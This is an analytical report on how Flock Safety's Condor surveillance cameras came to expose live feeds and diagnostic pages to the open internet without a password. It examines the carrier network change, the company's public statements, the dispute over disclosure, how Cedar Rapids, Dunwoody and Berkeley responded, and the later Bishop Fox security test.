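Flock told 404 Media that a "limited misconfiguration" had "since been remedied", according to The Verge Today's *Flock ai camera feeds exposed benn jordan*, a copy of Roth's report. In a statement on 23 December, Flock called the problem a "limited configuration issue" and said a page meant only for troubleshooting had been "temporarily accessible on the internet." It said it had promptly corrected the problem, updated the affected cameras and notified the customers concerned.

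Flock did not say there how the page had got onto the internet, or that it had no login. Nieland reported that the company did tell police in Cedar Rapids that anyone online could see the feeds without an account or password. A week after the first reports, PetaPixel wrote that Flock had declined to give further technical details.

"Configuration issue" describes only part of the problem. The network connection was set up wrongly, but the page had no password because Flock had built it that way.

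Flock also wrote that it had "recently identified and resolved" the issue, which reads as if its own staff had found it. They may have found it independently, but Koebler points out in 404 Media's January interview that the statement came after his article.

In early January Flock published a post titled "Has Flock Been Hacked?", which said that the company's cloud had never been compromised and that no attacker had ever accessed or taken customer data. H.C. van Pelt, who writes for the advocacy site HaveIBeenFlocked, criticized the post in an article also titled *Has Flock Been Hacked?* (2026). Van Pelt points out that Flock's contract defines "customer data" as what customers see through its web platform and excludes raw footage. Under that definition, a stranger could download a month of video from a Condor without accessing any customer data. Cedar Rapids's contract, however, counted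 footage as customer data, and van Pelt says a camera there had streamed a man being loaded into an ambulance.

Van Pelt is guessing that Flock had its contract in mind. Flock could also defend the sentence by saying that Jordan was not an attacker, since he opened a page that required no login. Either way, a city official who read that nobody had taken customer data would probably have assumed, wrongly, that this covered the Condor videos.

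### The carrier test and the carrier's change

The first explanation of the cause came in an email from Flock senior vice president Chris Colwell to police departments, which WPTV obtained through a public records request. He wrote that the affected cameras were in a standard testing process that checks whether Flock's devices work reliably with carriers such as Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile. WPTV gives no date for the email, but parts of it match the December statement almost word for word, so he probably sent it at about the same time.

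Castaldo wrote on 27 March 2026 that in 2025 one of Flock's carriers moved a small number of Condors from the private cellular network to the public one that phones use, but he didn't mention a test.

Both could be true. Flock may have been trying out some Condors with different carriers, and one carrier may have connected them to its ordinary network by mistake. This would explain why the problem affected only a few cameras, scattered across the country. A fault in one region of a carrier's network would more likely have exposed neighboring cameras.

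But the test makes Flock look worse than Castaldo's account does. Flock had little chance to prevent the exposure if a carrier moved the cameras without warning. If Flock had entered the cameras in a test of their network connections, however, it knew which cameras' connections might change and could have checked whether outsiders could reach them. Castaldo also calls the error rare, which is harder to accept if it happened during a standard process, because Flock would presumably run such tests often.

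The test also raises the question of whether customers had agreed to it. The exposed cameras were in working use, pointed at playgrounds and traffic. Field testing is useful because signal strength varies in ways that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, but a city might still want to know that its camera was in a trial. WPTV doesn't report any comment from Colwell on whether customers were asked.

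The carrier's identity is uncertain too. Van Pelt writes in *The Column Disappeared. So Did the Explanation* that Flock "blamed it on Verizon", but he cites no document for this. Castaldo names no carrier, and Colwell named three as examples. Neither WPTV nor van Pelt includes a comment from any of these carriers, so the only account of what the carrier did comes from Flock.

### How one network change removed the only barrier

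If Castaldo's account is right, the failure went like this:

1. Flock gave the diagnostic interface no login, so the page opened for any browser that could reach it.
2. Flock relied on the private cellular network to keep outsiders away from the page.
3. A carrier moved some of the cameras to its public network. The software on the cameras stayed the same.
4. The page went on opening for any browser that could reach it, which now meant browsers anywhere.
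5. Device search engines listed the pages, and Jordan came across them there.

An apartment building with a locked street door but no locks on the apartments has the same weakness. It is safe enough until somebody props the street door open, and then anyone can enter any apartment.

Castaldo's account probably leaves out a step. Strangers usually can't connect over the internet to a phone on the public cellular network, because carriers commonly put many phones behind one shared address or block incoming connections. A camera moved to an ordinary phone plan would often have had the same protection. But Gaines told DeleteMe's podcast that a browser could connect directly to the exposed Condors, so the carrier must have given them a kind of service that accepts incoming connections, which carriers do offer for business equipment. It is unknown whether someone at Flock or at the carrier chose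 it.

The move may also have caused no visible trouble, because the outgoing connection that carries video to Flock's cloud works much the same on a public network as on a private one. Police officers could have kept watching their cameras.

### What Flock says it fixed

Castaldo reports that Flock worked with the carrier to correct the network, built a way to detect such a move if it happens again, and began requiring technicians to enter a username and password for the diagnostic interface.

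Correcting the network closed the pages to strangers, but that alone would only have restored the arrangement that had just failed. The new detection should shorten any future exposure, but by how much depends on how quickly it raises an alarm, and Castaldo gives no figure for that. Elsewhere in the same post, he says that customers should expect a supplier to scan and monitor its infrastructure continuously, and that Flock does so. But neither he nor the December statement says that this monitoring found the exposed Condors. Such scans usually cover the internet addresses that a company knows to be its own, so they may have missed cameras that had moved to a carrier's addresses.

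The login matters most because, even after the carrier's mistake, it would have prevented this exposure by requiring Jordan to enter a password.

Castaldo leaves out the details needed to judge how strong the login is. One password for every Condor would be much weaker than a different one for each, because a single leak would open them all. This is a fair worry, since Gaines had found one built-in password shared across the Wi-Fi hotspots of Flock's plate-reader equipment. A page with a login also needs encryption, because otherwise someone able to intercept the connection could read the password. Jordan says in his Condor video that none of the data or footage on the exposed pages was encrypted. Koebler remarked in the January interview that encryption would have made no practical difference when anyone with the link could open the page, which was true in December.

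It is also not entirely clear which cameras have the login. Flock said in its public statement that it had sent security updates to "affected devices", but it told Cedar Rapids that the updates had gone "across the network." If only the affected cameras got them, other Condors would still have depended on the carrier alone. Castaldo describes a change to the interface in general, which suggests that Flock has since made the change everywhere or plans to.

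He doesn't say when Flock added the login either. If it was part of the December updates, Flock added it within days or weeks of learning about the problem, and a fix that quick would have taken little effort to make earlier. If the page never had a password before the fix, Flock had about two and a half years after the Condor's launch to add one.

### Who was responsible

Castaldo writes that good security is like an onion, whose many layers keep one failure from exposing everything. In his reply, van Pelt says Flock's version was more like a banana, with "a single layer that can easily be peeled away." He quotes the checks Castaldo says Flock carries out, from considering possible attacks during design to hiring people to try to break in, and asks how a page without a password got through all of them. He thinks the carrier's mistake doesn't excuse Flock, because Flock had relied on the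 carrier's settings to control who could watch the cameras.

Van Pelt adds that the arrangement was unsafe even when it worked, because employees of the carrier that runs the private network could also have opened the page. He describes a workforce the size of a small city with "unfettered access" to video of children playing. That is surely an exaggeration, since most of a carrier's employees sell phones or answer calls and can't get into a customer's private network. But some engineers probably could have reached the cameras, and a password would have kept them out too.

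Flock says the error was rare and gave nobody access to the company's cloud. The page was meant for technicians standing at the camera, which helps explain why it had no password. A technician who has driven out to fix a camera doesn't want to be stopped by an expired login, and a company that thinks only people on site can open a page may see little need for a password.

It matters that the cloud was safe, because Flock gathers its customers' footage there and a break-in could have exposed many more cameras. Jordan told DeleteMe's podcast that he had downloaded video from "Flock's ecosystem", but he describes in detail only opening individual cameras, so he and Castaldo don't really disagree about this. The damage was therefore limited to the cameras that the carrier moved. The cloud's security did not protect the people those cameras filmed, such as the man on rollerblades, who appeared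 on two of them.

The rarity of the error is a weaker defense. A second safeguard is useful because the first one occasionally fails, and requiring a password would have taken little effort. Castaldo nearly accepts this when he calls the new measures "compensating controls", meaning protections that make up for a weakness elsewhere, and says Flock added them however rare the error may be. Van Pelt's argument is stronger because, although the carrier may well have made the mistake that started the exposure, only Flock could decide whether the page required a password.

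### When Flock found out and when the feeds closed

Neither the December statement nor Castaldo's post gives the date Flock learned of the exposure. 404 Media must have been in touch with the company by 23 December, and probably earlier, because Roth's report of that day included Flock's reply. OECD's list of coverage has a Straight Arrow News report dated 22 December, with a note that the company claimed to have fixed the problem. Software wrote the note, and the article may have changed after it first appeared, so this is only moderately good evidence that Flock was already describing the problem as fixed on the day the story broke.

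Jordan's video suggests a slightly different order. In a clip replayed on DeleteMe's podcast, he says he found the pages "a few weeks ago" and that some of them were still public. The video came out on 22 December, according to TheTVDB's *This Flock Camera Leak is like Netflix For Stalkers* (2025). He must have recorded the clip somewhat earlier, so Flock could have closed the last pages before the release. The feeds most likely went offline on 22 December or in the few days before.

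His words are also the best evidence that the exposure lasted for weeks, the upper end of Koebler's estimate, though they don't show that any one camera was open the whole time. If some pages were open when he started and some were open when he recorded the video, Castaldo's "short amount of time" understates how long the exposure lasted.

### Whether Jordan should have told Flock first

Security researchers who find a weakness usually report it privately to the company and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. Castaldo says Jordan did not report his discovery to Flock, although Flock's program for researchers pays for such reports. He says Jordan instead "chose to conceal it" while he filmed and edited his video.

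Van Pelt accepts, from memory of the video, that Jordan sent Flock nothing beforehand. Law Officer wrote that Jordan "reached out to Flock and got the following response", but the article doesn't include a response. The writer may have meant Jordan's public offer to pay for security research, which was not a report about the Condors, or the older Flock statement that Jordan reads out in the video. Law Officer's claim is too weak to outweigh the accounts of Castaldo and van Pelt, who agree on this point but on little else.

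Van Pelt defends not telling Flock about the Condors, arguing that a warning would have given the company a second chance to "bury an issue". He says Flock received a researcher's report on its plate readers in early 2025 and months later had neither fixed the problems nor told its customers about them. Castaldo says the researcher, presumably Gaines, turned down the reward program, but Flock reviewed the findings anyway and had already fixed all of them or scheduled the work for the rest of 2025. He rates them all as low in severity.

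Castaldo later gave the critics evidence. In September 2026 he announced in a post for Flock Safety that older plate readers now had protection against tampered software, which addressed a publicly reported way to access their stored images. This appears to be one of the weaknesses in the 2025 research. If so, Flock either missed its own schedule or installed a fix that didn't fully work. Flock had, however, said in its November 2025 response that it had published an advisory and registered vulnerabilities in the public catalog that security specialists use.

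The earlier case is still a poor guide to what Flock would have done about the Condors. Changing how an old camera starts up takes months of engineering, and exploiting its weaknesses required getting hold of the device. Closing the Condor pages required a call to the carrier, and Flock seems to have closed them very soon after reporters got in touch. If someone had reported the exposure privately, Flock would probably have taken the playground feed offline within days.

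For a few weeks, Jordan knew that strangers could watch children through these cameras, and the cameras stayed open while he and Koebler gathered evidence. Then he told a large audience that some were still open. He could have recorded what he needed, warned Flock, waited until the feeds were offline and released the same video a little later. This is the weak point in van Pelt's argument that anyone who wanted to minimize harm would have done what Jordan did.

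He did have reasons to be wary of the company. In passages of the video that Slashdot quotes, he says that during and after his earlier research, police visited him and people he took for private investigators photographed his home. He doesn't show that Flock was involved in either. Flock may also have discouraged other researchers from contacting it. Castaldo says that the person behind the plate-reader research acquired the camera illegally, and van Pelt replies that nothing suggests this and that buying hardware is no crime.

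Van Pelt's argument about publicity is stronger. If Jordan had reported the pages privately, Flock might have closed them without the public hearing about it, and people who had walked past the cameras would not have known that strangers could watch them. That is a good reason to publish, but it doesn't explain why Jordan couldn't warn Flock first.

On 13 August 2026, Langley announced new ways to report vulnerabilities to Flock and new default limits on how long the company keeps data, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*. The magazine describes the changes as a response to months of public anger about abuse of the plate-reader database, so the Condor exposure was at most part of the reason for them.

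Jordan's video came out a day before Flock's statement. Castaldo misdates the video to January 2026, so a reader who relied on him would conclude that Flock had found the problem, fixed it and announced it before Jordan published anything.

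## What cities and police departments were told and what they did

Flock Safety said in its December statement that it had contacted the affected customers directly, but it did not name them. The best account of what a customer was told comes from a police news release in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Journalists and residents elsewhere had to rely on public records requests and questions at council meetings.

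### Cedar Rapids

Andersen (2025), in *Cedar Rapids installs new downtown security cameras*, reported on 30 July 2025 that Cedar Rapids had just put up five cameras downtown and expected to switch them on by the end of that week. These were probably the exposed Condors, and if so, their feeds were open to strangers for less than five months.

Flock contacted the police in the week of Christmas, according to Nieland. Hunter (2025), in *Metro security camera breach included Cedar Rapids*, reported that the police said they learned of the problem on Monday, 22 December, the day Jordan's video came out. Their news release said the exposure had affected at least one downtown camera. Nieland found it unclear how many cameras were exposed or for how long. Hunter's item, which passes on a report by the television station KCRG, refers to an issue with the city's "five Condor model cameras", which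 could mean that all five were exposed, but the "at least one" in the police release is safer.

Flock could presumably have told the police how many of their cameras were open to the internet. Either it didn't, or the police left the number out.

Jordan had watched from his home near Atlanta as police and medics in Cedar Rapids responded to a mental health call on Second Avenue, where one of the five new cameras stood. The man van Pelt describes being loaded into an ambulance was probably the patient. A person in that situation has more reason than most to mind being watched by strangers in another state, even if anyone walking past could also have seen him.

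Flock assured the city that safeguards would prevent further unauthorized access. The police passed this on and added that the camera system "continues to add value" to public safety. They also pointed to their internal rules on which employees may use the feeds and when. Those rules could not have prevented the unauthorized access, because viewing the exposed feeds did not require a police account.

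In November 2026 Cedar Rapids decided to leave Flock, though not necessarily because of the exposure. Police said that Axon, a police equipment company, offered better local control and efficiency across their systems, according to Billingham's *Cedar Rapids trades Flock cameras for Axon automated license plate readers* (2026). 97X's *Cedar Rapids Police Are Saying Goodbye to Flock. What's Next?* relays a CBS2 report that the Flock contract expires on 9 February 2027 and that Axon will supply the city's plate readers. Axon already had a ten-year, $14.6 million contract with the city. The plate readers will add about $98,000 a year for five years, according to KXEL's *Cedar Rapids Swaps License Reader Vendors* (2026).

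The KXEL and 97X reports are about plate readers. Neither mentions the exposure or says what will happen to the Condors downtown. The exposure may have made the city less committed to Flock, but the appeal of buying everything from one supplier explains the decision well enough.

### When Flock told its customers

The Cedar Rapids account supports Flock's statement that it notified customers directly. It doesn't show whether Flock did so before the story broke, because the notice and the video came on the same Monday and neither Nieland nor Hunter gives a time.

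Josh Thomas, speaking for Flock in a 2026 television report carried by the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, said the company changed all of the cameras within 48 hours of finding them. If he is right, and the last pages closed around 22 December, Flock learned of the exposure no earlier than about Saturday, 20 December. That timing would make a Monday notice prompt. It would also mean Flock found out just as 404 Media and Jordan were about to publish, so their reporting may well have led to both the fix and the notice.

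Colwell told police departments about the carrier test in an email that WPTV obtained. Flock left the test out of its public statement. WPTV doesn't say whether the email went only to departments with exposed cameras.

Flock's notices were for the cities and businesses that pay for the cameras, not for the people in the footage. Flock could hardly have written to those people without first identifying them from the video, as Jordan did with a few. But a city that knew which of its cameras had been exposed could have put up a sign beside each one.

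### Places that gave no answer

WPTV asked municipalities in its part of Florida whether they used the cameras and whether the exposure had affected them. The Vero Beach police said they had some, at $3,000 each, and that the exposure didn't involve them. They did not answer questions about how they check Flock's security. Every other municipality declined to say whether it used the cameras or was affected.

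Their silence is not evidence that they had exposed cameras, because police often don't disclose how many cameras they have or where they are. Agencies in the area had previously refused to give WPTV figures for their plate readers. That policy is harder to defend when the question is whether strangers could watch the town's residents, because a department can answer yes or no without revealing where any camera is.

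Brookhaven, where Jordan filmed himself on the Greenway, does not appear to have made a public statement about the exposure. It is unclear what police knew in Bakersfield, where Koebler tested two of the feeds, or whether Flock contacted them. The local television station KERO covered a community meeting about Flock there on 19 August 2026, eight months after the exposure. The debate it described was about plate readers, which had logged more than 850,000 plates in 30 days. Ariel Dyer, one of the speakers, said her biggest concern was "this data being out there for everyone to see." KERO's report doesn't mention that video from Bakersfield had already been exposed.

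Some camera owners may never have to release records about the exposure, because public records laws generally apply only to government bodies. Koebler thought that a shopping mall owned one of the two Bakersfield cameras he tested.

### Langley's "coordinated attack" email

WPTV also quotes an email in which Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told a police chief in Virginia that Flock and the police were "under coordinated attack." He blamed activist groups that he said wanted to defund the police and "normalize lawlessness." The news site Inside Investigator got the same text through a records request to the police in Manchester, Connecticut, where Flock had apparently sent it to everyone with an account.

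Langley sent the email on 8 December 2025, two weeks before 404 Media and Jordan published anything about the exposed Condors, although Inside Investigator presents it as a response to the exposure. In it he complains about "YouTube videos with misleading headlines", which probably refers to Jordan's November video on plate readers, and about people using public records requests as a weapon. If he had been writing about the Condors, Flock would have known about the open pages for two weeks while strangers could still watch them, which would contradict Thomas's figure of 48 hours.

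The email still shaped what police expected. Three days earlier, Colwell had written to departments about an "era of unprecedented misinformation" and offered them 30-minute question sessions with Langley and other Flock officials. So when Jordan's next video appeared, many officers had already heard from Flock that such videos were part of a campaign against them. After Colwell then told them that Jordan's claims were inaccurate, a police chief with no technical staff would have had little reason to look further.

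### Whether the footage was "customer data"

Flock's obligations to a city after an exposure depend partly on the contract. Van Pelt points out that Flock's standard terms count only what a customer sees through the web platform as "customer data", while Cedar Rapids's terms include the footage. He takes the wording of Cedar Rapids's terms from what the city told the American Civil Liberties Union of Iowa and University of Iowa researchers.

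Under the standard wording, a Condor clip is customer data when an officer plays it on Flock's platform, but arguably only raw footage when a stranger downloads it from the camera. If Flock promised a city to report unauthorized access to customer data, it could argue that the promise didn't cover the stranger's download. It couldn't argue this in Cedar Rapids, because the exposure there was a breach of customer data on any ordinary reading of the words van Pelt quotes.

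Flock might reply that it wrote the standard definition to settle who owns unedited recordings, and that it would treat a leak of raw footage as a security incident anyway. Van Pelt does not quote either contract's clause on breaches, so the definition may not decide the matter. State breach laws probably wouldn't help a city much, since they mostly cover records such as Social Security numbers and bank details.

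AJC's *Researcher accessed Flock cameras that had no passwords* (2026) reduces the public argument to whether Jordan's visit was a hack or "unauthorized access". Flock may have the better case on "hack", but a city wants to know whether outsiders saw its video, and a company can truthfully deny having been hacked without answering that.

### Dunwoody's delayed contract

Hunyar, who had walked on the Greenway, saw Jordan's video and began contacting council members in Dunwoody, Georgia, about ten miles from the path. He later filed dozens of public records requests about the city's use of Flock.

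On 23 February 2026 the council considered a one-year contract for Flock's 911 dispatch software, which is unrelated to the Condors. Members questioned the company and the police for more than an hour, according to *Dunwoody City Council votes to defer Flock contract over data use concerns* (Atlanta Community Press Collective (ACPC), 2026). Council member Catherine Lautenbacher asked about the live feeds from the Greenway. Kerry McCormack, a public relations manager at Flock, answered that the company had proactively published a blog post about the problem, and blamed the carrier, Verizon Wireless. This supports van Pelt's statement that Flock blamed Verizon, which Castaldo left out of his account a month later. However, Flock posted its first statement the day after 404 Media's article, so it was not proactive.

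McCormack also told the council that "our customers' data has never been hacked." He didn't say whether that data included the video on the cameras.

The council voted unanimously to wait until 23 March so that the city's lawyers and security specialists could meet Flock. Besides the exposure, the council was concerned that the city was sharing its camera data with 1,864 other agencies, including a railroad and the Alabama Department of Revenue. Flock had also just removed a promise not to sell customer data from its terms, calling the sentence redundant. Mayor Lynn Deutsch objected that the terms of a one-year subscription could change nine months in. At the same meeting, the council still approved a funding agreement that included a second Flock drone.

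The council put off the vote again in March. Axios' *After delays and security concerns, Dunwoody approves Flock agreement* (2026) attributes both delays to Jordan, who had shown the city's leaders how he got into the cameras. That gives him too much credit, because much of the February meeting was about data sharing and contract terms. But his video did get Hunyar involved, whose records requests later uncovered several of the council's other concerns.

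On 13 April the council unanimously approved the software for $15,000, and Axios reports that it also approved a $200,000 drone program. Thirteen of the 15 residents who spoke at the meeting opposed Flock, according to ACPC's *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026). The city had won some concessions by then. A new master agreement bars Flock from training its computer models on Dunwoody's data and requires it to alert the city to any security breach. Deutsch said Flock would also stop using the city for demonstrations, after Hunyar found that Flock employees had viewed cameras at the Jewish community center.

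The duty to report breaches is the concession most relevant to the Condor exposure. Its value depends on how "breach" is defined, since a company that calls an open camera a "configuration issue" may not think it has a breach to report. Jordan told Axios that cities should get an independent security audit before they hire a surveillance company. An audit might have found that the cameras had no password.

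### Berkeley's proposed Condors

The police in Berkeley, California, wanted to buy Condors. The city council had approved a move to the solar-powered model in March 2025, well before the exposure, but the police still needed authority to sign a contract. In the City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026), a proposal for the council meeting of 24 March, they asked for up to $310,000 over four years. The plan included 16 cameras, alongside drones, investigative software and a renewal of the city's 52 plate readers.

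The proposal's explanation for choosing Flock doesn't mention the exposed Condors. It says that staff had checked with agencies whose troubles had made the news, and that all the concerns came from overly permissive default settings. This may be a fair account of the disputes over sharing plate data, but it doesn't fit the Condors, because no city had chosen or could have changed the setting that left the diagnostic interface without a login.

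The City Attorney's Office had, however, negotiated a term that would require Flock to notify Berkeley promptly of "any security incident or data breach" and describe its scope. "Security incident" is broader than "breach", and it would be hard to argue that the requirement didn't cover a camera streaming to the open internet.

The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), a civilian oversight body, approved a letter about Flock on 11 March, with three members in favor and one abstaining. The eight-page letter, printed in *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), mentions the exposure in one sentence. It gives the number of cameras as 67 and dates the discovery to January 2026, a month after it actually happened. Most of the other incidents it lists involve outside agencies searching license plate data, in some cases for immigration enforcement.

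The board raised two points that would matter to a city with an exposed Condor. The draft agreement limited Flock's total liability to the previous year's fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 for each program. The board also wrote that the city had no enforceable way to penalize Flock for security failures, but the police proposal says Flock had agreed to financial penalties for breaches. The board received the draft less than 27 hours before its meeting, and that version may not have included the penalties.

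The board also wanted the city to check the access logs of Flock's platform at least once a month. Those checks could reveal an outside agency searching Berkeley's license plate data, but they would have missed visitors to an exposed Condor, because those visitors connected directly to the camera and did not appear in the platform's logs.

Council member Cecilia Lunaparra opposed any contract with Flock. Her written proposal, published by the City of Berkeley (2026), cites "reported security failures in neighboring jurisdictions". This more likely refers to Mountain View, which is also in the San Francisco Bay Area, than to the Condors. Mountain View police had found in January that agencies elsewhere could search the city's plate data without permission.

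On 7 May, the council voted five to four to extend the plate-reader contract for up to a year, and it sent the fixed cameras and drones out for competitive bids, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026). Mayor Adena Ishii, who voted no, said she trusted neither Flock nor the federal government. The members who voted yes talked about crime, public trust and the risk of data leaks. None of the officials quoted by The Berkeley Scanner or Local News Matters mentioned the exposed Condors.

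Berkeley kept the plate readers and put off the Condors, even though the loudest objections were about immigration and plate data. The likely reason is that the police already had the plate readers and credited them with helping in more than 161 cases, while the Condors had not been installed. Flock may still win the Condor contract in the bidding.

According to The Berkeley Scanner's paraphrase, Flock's representative Trevor Chandler said at the May meeting that the company had fixed its problems in 2025, mostly in August, and had no new breaches since. He was answering criticism of data sharing and may have meant only that. A council member who thought he meant security in general would not have learned that strangers had been watching Condor feeds the previous December.

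### Lawsuits and official action

The court cases in the Berkeley board's letter are also about plate data, and two of them began before the exposure became public. California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 over its sharing of plate data with federal agencies, and Oakland faced a suit in November over outside searches of its system. A class action filed after the exposure became public, on 26 February 2026, accuses Flock of violating a California privacy law on plate readers, so a win for the plaintiffs would do little for people filmed by Condor cameras.

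The board counted at least 42 jurisdictions that had ended or paused contracts with Flock by March 2026, though not necessarily because of the exposed Condor feeds. Mountain View's police chief shut down all 30 of the city's cameras in February 2026 and said he had lost confidence in the company because of unauthorized access to license plate data.

It is unclear whether any regulator has looked into the exposed Condors. In Iowa, van Pelt asked the state's Department of Public Safety for records of security disclosures by Flock or its customers, and reported in January 2026 that Flock and its customers had not made the disclosures he considers mandatory. His complaint concerns Flock's use of overseas contractors and the weaknesses that researchers reported in February 2025. It does not establish whether Flock or Cedar Rapids told the state about the downtown cameras.

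## What security testing before and after the exposure adds

Flock Safety ended its December statement by calling the exposure "an isolated configuration issue and not indicative of a broader or ongoing concern." Even if the carrier's mistake was isolated, the missing password might not have been, because a company that leaves one page without a login may have made similar choices elsewhere. Jon Gaines had examined other Flock products before the exposure, and a firm hired by Flock tested most of the product line, including the Condor type, soon afterward.

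### Gaines's research on other Flock devices

Gaines (2025), in *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem*, studied plate readers, gunshot detectors and the small computers that support them, all bought second-hand. He did not examine the Condor. The paper, published on 5 November 2025, lists 45 vulnerabilities, including weak login checks, poor use of encryption and outdated components. Twenty-two had CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known flaws.

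Some retellings exaggerate these results. The website SimeonOnSecurity reports 51 findings in the paper and refers to "over 50 critical vulnerabilities". The higher count may come from another version of the paper, but "critical" doesn't match the official scores. *Flock Safety Vulnerabilities*, an online listing, gives an average score of 5.6 out of 10 for Flock's 15 published CVE records, which is medium severity. None of the 15 is on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used.

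Flock rated the flaws lower still. Flock Safety's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (May 2025) rated the first reported flaws low in severity. It said an attacker would need physical access to the device, which usually hangs on a pole out of easy reach, and would have to know how to debug it. Flock saw no need at the time to fix devices already in use, though it promised software updates. It repeated the argument about physical access the day after Gaines's paper came out. In March 2026 Castaldo added that the researcher's plate reader had never gone to a customer or received the normal updates, which would have made most of the findings moot.

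Castaldo's "low" rating is too generous for at least one flaw. vuln.today's *Flock Safety* listing shows a score of 9.8, which is critical. The scoring system doesn't allow a score that high for a flaw that requires physical access to the device, so whoever scored it thought an attacker could exploit it over a network. But the listing gives only an estimated 0.1% chance that anyone will exploit it in the near future. Van Pelt complains that Castaldo never names the scale he used, and says that many of the findings count as high under the US Department of Justice's framework.

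### Stealing a camera and opening a web page

To steal a plate reader, a thief has to climb a pole, can take only one at a time and leaves an obvious gap. Gaines also needed technical skill to break into his devices. Watching a Condor feed required no such skill, only a browser and a link. One person in another country could go through dozens of cameras in an evening, and the cameras' owners would see nothing wrong.

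A theft in 2026 shows some of what an attacker with physical access can get. Cox (2026), in *Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software*, reported on 16 September that a group had torn down a plate reader above a road, copied nearly all of its storage and recovered an encryption key. The key opened videos of thousands of passing vehicles, though much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. The camera had photographed 50,200 vehicles in 21 days, according to Constantin (2026), in *Why just destroy them*. That is about 2,400 a day, so the videos may cover only a few days of traffic. The theft doesn't appear to have compromised Flock's wider cloud network, according to a former Secret Service cybercrime expert cited by Sinkewicz (2026) in *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive*.

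The theft still weakens Flock's earlier reassurances. In May 2025 the company said that someone holding a device could not get at footage because the device keeps it so briefly. This camera had also been working for weeks, so Castaldo can't dismiss it as one that never went into service. Cox adds that the camera's software detects people as well as vehicles, so Flock's description of its plate readers as focused "on vehicles, not people" is incomplete.

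But the thieves got footage from only one camera, whereas the Condor exposure opened dozens at once.

Flock's plate readers and Condors both relied on an assumption about who could reach the device. Flock responded to the plate-reader research by pointing out that an attacker would have to be at the camera. It apparently left the Condor's diagnostic interface without a password for much the same reason, expecting only technicians on site to open it. This shared assumption is the best evidence that the weakness in the Condor's design was not a one-off. After the May 2025 notice, Flock had more than seven months to check which of its other products depended on the assumption before 404 Media and Jordan reported the exposed Condors.

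### The Bishop Fox test

Flock announced in early February 2026 that it had hired Bishop Fox to test its security, and promised that the results would be "communicated transparently", according to Security Systems News' *Flock Safety engages Bishop Fox to bolster cybersecurity for public safety platform*. The announcement described the testing as still to come, but Flock now says it ran from 12 January to 27 March. Bishop Fox examined plate readers, PTZ cameras (the Condor's type), gunshot detectors, phone apps, Flock's main software and its cloud. The testers could read all of Flock's source code, which helps them find weaknesses an outsider might miss.

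Gaines had nothing like this access. Castaldo (2026), in *Holding Ourselves to the Highest Standard to Protect Community Data*, explains that Flock gives it only to firms that carry liability insurance, have their staff fingerprinted for checks and sign a confidentiality agreement. These conditions are reasonable for work on systems that hold police evidence, but they rule out most independent researchers. The confidentiality agreement also presumably limits what Bishop Fox can say publicly if it disagrees with Flock's account of the test.

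On 22 September Flock published a summary by Castaldo. It gives a total of 36 issues, 24 of them fixed and independently confirmed, but the totals don't match his breakdown by severity.

| Severity | Issues | Fixed | Not fully fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Medium | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Low | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum of the breakdown | 28 | 25 | 3 |
| Flock's stated totals | 36 | 24, independently confirmed | 12 in progress, accepted as risks or not yet confirmed |

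Eight issues are missing from the breakdown. They may be minor observations, which testers often record without a severity rating, and Castaldo mentions "nominal risks" that Flock decided to watch. Flock may also have fixed 25 issues but had only 24 of the fixes confirmed, which would explain the extra fix. Castaldo says Bishop Fox verified the repairs to all the critical and high issues, but he doesn't say so for every medium and low one. Neither gap is alarming in itself, but a city official reading the summary can't tell what the other eight issues were.

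Two of the three medium-severity issues not fully fixed are partly repaired. The third is the old version of Android on Flock's first-generation plate readers. Castaldo says it is the same general issue that an independent researcher, evidently Gaines, identified in 2025, and that Flock will keep writing its own security patches instead of replacing the cameras. In March he had called all of that researcher's findings low in severity, but the test results rate this one as medium, so Bishop Fox apparently considered it more serious than he had. An independent firm with full access therefore confirmed at least part of Gaines's work.

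### What the test shows about the Condors

The public summary shows very little about the Condors. Castaldo doesn't break the results down by product, so it's unclear how many of the nine critical and high issues, if any, concern the Condor. He doesn't mention the December exposure, the carrier or the diagnostic interface. He writes that none of the issues led to anyone outside Flock accessing customer data or systems, but he is referring to the weaknesses that Bishop Fox found, not to the people who watched the exposed feeds.

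Bishop Fox started its test 20 days after Flock announced that it had corrected the problem. So a clean result for the diagnostic interface would be good evidence that the repair worked, but it would not show how long the pages had been open or who had visited them.

Bishop Fox may have tested the page before it had a login, since Castaldo announced the login only on 27 March, the last day of testing. Flock could have added it after the testers complained. The full report, which only customers can download, might show whether the page had a login when it was tested.

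If Bishop Fox had run the same test a year earlier, it would probably have found only one of the two causes of the exposure. Testers reading the source code should have noticed that the page required no password. They would have been much less likely to discover that a carrier had moved customers' cameras to a public network, because Flock's list of what Bishop Fox tested doesn't include the carriers' networks.

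Castaldo also says that Flock pays outside specialists every year to try to break into its systems. If earlier tests included the Condor, which had been on sale since 2023, either the testers overlooked the missing password or they reported it and Flock didn't fix it. If the tests didn't include the Condor, Flock was selling police a camera that its annual test didn't cover. Any of these possibilities would suggest that the carrier wasn't solely at fault.

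The summary has also replaced an older post, "Has Flock Been Hacked?", which Flock published at the same web address in January 2026, so old links now lead to the test results. Van Pelt quotes the January post as calling the plate-reader flaws "theoretical". Cox reported on the stolen camera eight months later. Flock may simply have wanted visitors to find its newest material, but the change makes its earlier claims harder to check.

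### Whether Bishop Fox was independent

Van Pelt says that Castaldo co-founded Security Tinkerers, a community for security chiefs, with Will Lin, and that Lin sits on Bishop Fox's board. He criticizes Castaldo for leaving this out when discussing outside checks on Flock's security.

Castaldo and Lin are connected through Security Tinkerers. Flock Safety (2025) described Castaldo as a founding board member of the group when it announced his appointment, and Bishop Fox's *CISO Stories featuring Will Lin, Founding Team Member at ForgePoint Capital* describes Lin as the group's co-creator and an investor in Bishop Fox. Lin's seat on Bishop Fox's board is less certain. The investment firm ForgePoint Capital listed him as a Bishop Fox director in an announcement from several years earlier, but Bishop Fox's list of directors and advisers as of November 2026 doesn't include him. He may have left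 before Flock hired the company, or after the test.

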